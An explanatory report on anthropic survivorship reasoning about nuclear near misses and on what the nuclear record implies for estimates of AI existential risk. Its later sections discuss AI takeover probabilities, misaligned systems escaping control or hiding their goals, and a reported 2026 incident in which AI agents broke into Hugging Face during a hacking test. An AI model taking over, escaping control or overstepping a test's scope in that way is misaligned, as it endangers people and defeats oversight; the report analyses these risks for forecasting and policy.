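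Michael Vassar raised another problem, which Jessica Taylor relayed along with the Cold War model. After a war that leaves survivors, people rebuild, and their descendants are observers too. If nuclear wars were common and the later populations were large enough, a randomly chosen person would probably live after at least one war. We should then expect to find evidence of past nuclear mass deaths, but we haven't found any. In the formula, d shrinks as the population recovers, and the share of people who see peace in the dangerous multiverse falls back towards 20%.

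### Simulated worlds

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested that the survivorship effect could be strong even if most people survive a nuclear war, because the war "just has to render our world unlikely to be simulated". The idea is that advanced civilisations may run detailed simulations of eras like ours, with conscious people in them. If they run enough, most people who seem to live in our era are simulated.

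Kokotajlo guessed that the purpose might be acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's behaviour, for instance by simulating one another. Societies ravaged by nuclear war might make poor trading partners because they might never rebuild, or might take too long to be worth simulating. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, added that the simulators might shut down a simulation once a nuclear war had made advanced AI unlikely.

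Suppose 80 of every 100 real worlds have a nuclear war, and future civilisations simulate each of the 20 peaceful worlds a thousand times and never simulate the others. More than 99% of people would then see a peaceful record, even if the wars killed nobody. The same would be true if only 20 real worlds in 100 had a war, so we could learn almost nothing from a peaceful record about which case we are in.

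Kokotajlo was unsure what followed from this and worked through it in a dialogue with himself. He compared a safe world, where nuclear war is rare, with a dangerous one, where it is common, and asked which policy would be the best hedge between them. He reasoned that what simulated people do makes little difference, so the policy should suit people who are not in a simulation. Most of the real people with evidence like ours are in the safe world, so he tentatively concluded that we should treat nukes as not dangerous, or nuclear war as unlikely. He had first written that the best policy was "to treat nukes as dangerous", but corrected this as a typo.

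With the numbers above, 80 of 100 real worlds are peaceful under the safe hypothesis and 20 of 100 under the dangerous one. Someone who follows Kokotajlo's policy should therefore act on odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the safe hypothesis, as if there were no survivorship effect.

Finnveden reached much the same view. If we are in a simulation, nuclear war is more likely, but the simulation will not last long even without one, so we would have only short-term reasons to prevent a war. If we think the chance that we are outside a simulation is high enough for the long-term future to dominate our decisions, we should assume that we are outside one. This reasoning doesn't work for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because a war would be just as bad for those people in a simulation.

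The argument also depends heavily on a guess about what the simulators want. In Kokotajlo's version, they skip worlds that have had a nuclear war. Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* starts from a similar idea, that surviving worlds remember or simulate their past and dead worlds do not, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Karlin thinks that advanced AI is the main threat to survival and that nuclear war "was never a true existential risk", so a catastrophe that set back AI by years or decades might be what allows a world to survive and later simulate its past. On this view, we should be more inclined to expect a disaster such as a war between the United States and China, possibly a nuclear one.

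### Sandberg's estimate from near misses

Anders Sandberg, who wrote the original anthropic shadow paper with Ćirković and Bostrom, tried to measure the effect using near misses and described the result in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He started by treating every annual probability of nuclear war from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updated on each year without one. This gave a risk of roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. When asked how much survivorship would raise that figure, he said "probably not even twice as high".

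The starting point he described gives a slightly higher figure. After n years without a war, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), which is 1.4% after 70 years. The median is just under 1%, and there is about a 7% chance that the true risk is below 0.1%.

Sandberg estimated the effect of survivorship by modelling history as a series of random moves between states, some closer to nuclear war than others. If war kills everyone, most histories that come close to it end with no observers, so the survivors' records should contain unusually few near misses. If war kills only some people, the effect is weaker. A strong survivorship effect should therefore have reduced the number of near misses on record from the years when arsenals were largest.

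Sandberg found roughly the opposite. He took the many near misses at the height of the Cold War, including the Petrov incident, as slight evidence that we are safer. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, had expected a long list of near misses to make the risk look higher. He asked whether Sandberg meant that the last step to war must be very rare, since people refuse to launch even when they come close, and Sandberg agreed this was a good way to see it.

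In a simpler model, each near miss independently has a chance c of turning into a war that kills everyone. Survivors then see, on average, a fraction 1 − c of the near misses expected without a survivorship effect. If c is 90%, nine tenths of them are missing from the record. If c is 5%, the record looks almost normal, yet one near miss a year would still mean an annual risk of 5%. An almost normal record is therefore evidence against a strong survivorship effect, but it doesn't show that the world is safe.

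It also requires knowing how many near misses there would have been without any selection. Large arsenals came with more weapons on alert, more warning systems and more tension, all of which produce false alarms. If these factors doubled the number of near misses while selection removed half of them, the record would show no change.

Sandberg himself called the argument "a very weak update", thought the chance of a mistake in this kind of reasoning was "tremendously high", and said he would not want to take it to disarmament talks in Geneva. He does not appear to have published the model. The interview page links only to the 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues, whose examples are natural catastrophes. Finnveden suspected in 2020 that nobody had written up the nuclear version.

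The formula above gives some independent support for the factor of two. This calculation keeps the same starting point but replaces the chance of 70 peaceful years with the share of living people who would see them. If a war kills 63% of people, the average estimate rises from 1.4% to about 1.8% a year. If it kills 95%, the estimate rises to about 2.7%, still slightly less than double the original 1.4%.

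### How much the starting estimate matters

In *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that disputes about nuclear risk and anthropics are about how confident we were to begin with. Dynomight imagines someone in October 1962 who thinks that the Cuban missile crisis had a 25% chance of becoming a nuclear war and that there is a 4% chance of an equally severe crisis each year. Together these imply a 1% risk of nuclear war each year. Dynomight then asks how far 62 years of peace should lower that estimate.

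Dynomight answers with a variation on Russian roulette. You learn something from surviving a pull of the trigger if you were unsure how your revolver was loaded, but not if you already knew that every revolver has bullets in half of its chambers. Similarly, someone completely confident in their estimate of nuclear risk would learn nothing about that risk from surviving.

Someone with a broad prior thinks the annual risk of a nuclear war is about 1% but could easily be anywhere from 0 to 5%. After 62 years without one, their estimate falls to 0.637%. Someone with a narrow prior is sure the risk is very close to 1%, and their estimate falls only to 0.986%. Dynomight thinks the broad prior is more reasonable, because the politics that could lead to nuclear war are far too complicated for anyone to be so sure of the risk.

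If both priors are beta distributions, the standard form for beliefs about an unknown probability, each is equivalent to a certain amount of past experience. The broad prior is like having watched about 109 years and seen roughly one nuclear war. The narrow prior is like having watched about 4,400 years and seen 44, which is far more experience than anyone has.

Dynomight, like Thomas, treats survival as ordinary evidence, but the choice of prior would matter a lot even if both were wrong about that. After 62 years of peace, the 1/(n + 2) rule gives 1.6% a year, two and a half times the figure from the broad prior. Correcting for a war that kills 63% of people changes the estimate much less than the choice of prior does. If someone starts at 1% with the broad prior, even a complete anthropic shadow could only cancel the update, raising the estimate from 0.637% back to 1%.

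## What the nuclear record implies about AI risk

The two camps argue about nuclear weapons largely because they disagree about AI. In July 2020 Buck Shlegeris wrote that optimists tended to put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, while people in his own camp tended to say 40–80%. He thought people working to prevent such risks were split about evenly between the camps, though the optimists had recently argued for their estimates more thoroughly.

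Rohin Shah was at the top of the optimists' range. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, his "extremely rough" guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. A year later, in a comment on Shlegeris's essay, he put the risk at about 10%.

Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He gave no number when Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He said catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals disastrously at odds with ours, is plausible enough to justify his career. But he said he knew of no compelling argument that it happens by default.

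In 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. That is just under his camp's old range, but it covers only one decade. He also mostly agreed with researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Together these figures imply an extinction risk of about 9%, which an optimist could accept. The camps are further apart if permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, as it usually does.

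Other people's estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses.

### How much evidence each estimate needs

Shah's comment on the essay shows why a story about recklessness rarely changes an optimist's mind. He starts by estimating the probability that an accident with a given powerful technology will directly cause human extinction. Knowing nothing else, he would give this a low probability, because people try not to go extinct and at most one technology can cause our extinction. He suggests 0.1%, which he thinks is high for an average technology but perhaps fair for AI.

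Shah then measures the evidence in log-odds, the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so an update of +1 multiplies the odds by ten. Going from 0.1% to 10% takes an update of about +2, to 50% takes +3, and to 90% takes nearly +4. The optimist has therefore already made a large update towards danger, and the pessimist needs evidence for an even larger one. Shah is tempted to ask "where do you think the 10% comes from?" when people give him a single example of something going wrong.

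If each story of recklessness independently doubled the odds of catastrophe, someone who started at 0.1% would need about seven stories to reach 10% and about ten to reach 50%. But an optimist who has already counted seven would expect an eighth, so the eighth would be weaker evidence than the independence assumption implies.

Shah said he had not really reached his estimate this way, and the 0.1% is only an illustration. The table shows what happens with other starting points:

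| Starting probability | Update to reach 10% | Update to reach 50% | Update to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +3.05 | +4.00 | +4.95 |
| 0.1% | +2.05 | +3.00 | +3.95 |
| 1% | +1.04 | +2.00 | +2.95 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.95 | +1.91 |

The distance between an optimist at 10% and a pessimist at 50% is always 0.95, or about three stories, but how far the optimist has already updated depends on where they started. An optimist who started at 0.1% has made two thirds of the pessimist's update, and one who started at 1% has made about half. Someone might also start at 10%, perhaps because they think building machines more capable than people is unlike inventing any other technology. They have not yet counted any stories, so Shah's question is no objection to their view.

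Shah's starting estimate of 0.1% is also for a narrower claim than the one the camps disagree about. It covers accidents that directly cause extinction, whereas existential risk also includes deliberate misuse and permanent loss of control, so the starting estimate for existential risk should be higher.

### Whether people do better when the stakes are high

In the dialogue, the optimist expects people to do better on problems with "actual big stakes". The pessimist sees no sign of this, because people did not handle nuclear weapons noticeably better than less important problems. Vaniver compared humanity, as the pessimist sees it, to a toddler who cannot tell which things are dangerous, so the harm depends only on what is within reach. On the optimist's view, people leave many small problems unsolved because solving them isn't worth it, but would deal with a big one.

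Vaniver noted that past failures can't easily settle this, because it depends on what people would have done if the stakes had been different. Governments have done too little about climate change, but they might have done more if it threatened to kill everyone.

Shah cited a survey about how covid had affected biological risk as evidence against his own view. The experts were somewhat more pessimistic than his view predicted, though he thought they were more optimistic than Shlegeris's view predicted. He gave most weight to their answers about natural pandemics, because he expects a warning to help most against the same kind of danger.

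His 2025 interview has a more encouraging example. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety, and with perhaps one exception they named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. This suggests that people take the risk more seriously as the technology gets more powerful. But changing their minds is only the first step, and these researchers worked with the technology every day.

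### Accident or conflict

Shah's filter applies mainly to accidents, which almost everyone wants to prevent. A misaligned AI system escaping control would be an accident in this sense, but a war fought with AI or a group using AI to seize power would not.

Competition can make accidents more likely. A company that spends longer on safety may fall behind one that doesn't, even if neither wants a disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" that makes the risks more acute.

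Nuclear near misses also combined accident with rivalry. The false alarm Petrov handled was an accident, but dangerous only because two hostile states had missiles aimed at each other. The nuclear record is therefore more relevant to AI than, say, the safety record of airlines, where nobody gains an advantage over an enemy by flying dangerously.

An optimist has less reason to expect restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons, because the incentives differ. Even a selfish leader had a strong reason not to launch nuclear weapons, since retaliation was likely. A company that trains a more powerful model can expect to make money from it, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone.

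### Skill, luck or an easy problem

The difference between skill and luck in Vaniver's poker example also matters for AI. Shah guessed that he might put existential risk from AI at "like 30%" if he adopted the pessimist's model, in which people have basically never succeeded at this kind of coordination and have avoided accidents only by luck. That is still below the pessimists' 40–80%, so Shah would remain less pessimistic than they are even if he fully accepted their view of the historical record. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as differing views on how hard it is to align AI systems.

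In a rough calculation, different readings of the nuclear record change the estimate of AI risk by about a factor of two. Suppose the risk is Shah's 30% if people have been lucky and 5% if they are skilled. Someone who gives the two explanations even odds should put AI risk at 17.5%. If the absence of nuclear war favours skill by 3 to 1, as in the earlier example with forecasts of 90% and 30%, the estimate falls to about 11%. If the pessimist's bets on conduct also count, and the combined evidence favours luck by 2 to 1, the estimate rises to about 22%.

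A third explanation is that nuclear war was hard to start. A poker player who wins because the other players are terrible will do badly at a stronger table. The optimist hints at something like this at the end of the dialogue, by suggesting that the pessimist is "just really confused about how dangerous things are". If this is why there was no nuclear war, we can learn little about AI from the record.

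Suppose skill, luck and an easy problem start out equally likely, and that skill and an easy problem each gave a 90% chance of no nuclear war, against 30% for luck. The absence of nuclear war then raises the probability of skill only from 33% to 43%, because an easy problem explains it just as well. If AI risk is 5% with skill and 30% otherwise, the overall estimate of AI risk falls from about 22% to 19%. Survival may be ordinary evidence that nuclear risk was low, but we can learn little from it about AI risk unless we also know why nuclear risk was low.

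Some of the known reasons why there has been no nuclear war don't apply to AI. The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before responding worked because a retaliatory force could survive long enough to be used. That practice offers no obvious protection against an AI system that people have already lost control of. A general habit of distrusting alarming computer output might carry over better.

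Shah is similarly careful about AI's own record. In 2025 he said that success in aligning current systems was not much evidence about future ones, because the problems that worried him, such as overseeing systems whose reasoning people can't follow, had not yet arisen. This is compatible with his argument from nuclear weapons, because those weapons could already have caused a catastrophe when people avoided one.

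Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That is a good reason not to treat a probability from the nuclear era as fixed, though people may still choose badly.

### Coordination or risk assessment

Dagon, another commenter, thought the essay had misdiagnosed the problem. Dagon wrote that humanity is "AMAZING at coordination", citing the many people who cooperate to make a pencil, but lacks a way to give enormous risks enough weight. Vaniver replied that better risk assessment would not be enough, because people also damage shared resources when the benefits go to a few and the costs are spread widely. Dagon answered that extinction is an infinite cost that falls on everyone, including those who take the risk. Vaniver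 pointed out that someone who cares mostly about their own life will treat a risk to the whole world much like a risk to themselves.

People often accept risks to themselves. A company founder who stands to gain enormous wealth or influence might accept a 5% chance of dying, even though the same gamble also risks eight billion other lives.

In 2025 Shah gave an answer close to Dagon's. He said that by far the biggest obstacle to a global pause in AI progress was that people don't agree that AI will take over the world, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to resolve that disagreement. If he is right, coordination might improve quickly once the danger was clear.

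But some of the people who could slow AI development already say that the danger is serious. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead major AI companies, and asks what prevents them from agreeing to pause. They are rich, powerful and clever, and the group includes a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. To the objection that China's leader would also have to agree, Grace responds by suggesting that one of them may be able to call him.

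Grace's post is a short list of questions, and it doesn't explain how anyone would verify a pause or what the companies would offer China. Its best point is that people may be calling coordination impossible before the most capable people have seriously tried it. These four kept building after assessing the risk as high, which counts against Dagon's explanation, at least for them.

### Warnings and proposals in 2026

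In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Leading AI companies became more interested in limits in the following months. In September, Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

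The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI's suggested measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI had already published its own figures, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this helps competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

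Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Similarly, when the first SALT agreement capped missile launchers in the 1970s, both sides fitted more warheads to each missile.

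This report infers how the two camps would read these events from the 2020 dialogue; neither Shlegeris nor Shah has stated these readings. A pessimist could treat the break-in as another reckless act of the kind they would have bet on, because a leading company tested hacking agents without keeping them contained. They could add that a six-week delay is short, and that the companies have so far produced proposals and voluntary steps but no binding agreement. An optimist could reply that the break-in was far from a catastrophe, and that within five months two fierce rivals had published sensitive data and begun discussing common limits. Shah had said he expected people to see many problems in advance and do something about them.

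His other views are less encouraging. In 2025 he said that a company can get out of a public commitment if it wants to, and gave the example of Anthropic, which had weakened the wording of its safety policy. He thought the change was sensible because the best safety measures change as research advances, and he preferred outside experts with enough access to check what companies do. He also worried that governments would fall behind AI companies because they would be slower to use AI in their own work. In 2020 he had doubted that a warning about one kind of alignment failure would do much to prevent another. If he was right, companies may respond to the break-in by containing their agents better, but not get much better at noticing a system that hides its goals.

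The camps could avoid repeating the argument about 1945 by writing down their predictions now. Suppose the optimist gives a 50% chance that the leading companies will adopt a common capability limit by the end of 2027 and delay at least one model because of it, while the pessimist gives 10%. If this happens, the odds should shift towards the optimist by a factor of 5. If it doesn't, they should shift towards the pessimist by a factor of 1.8.
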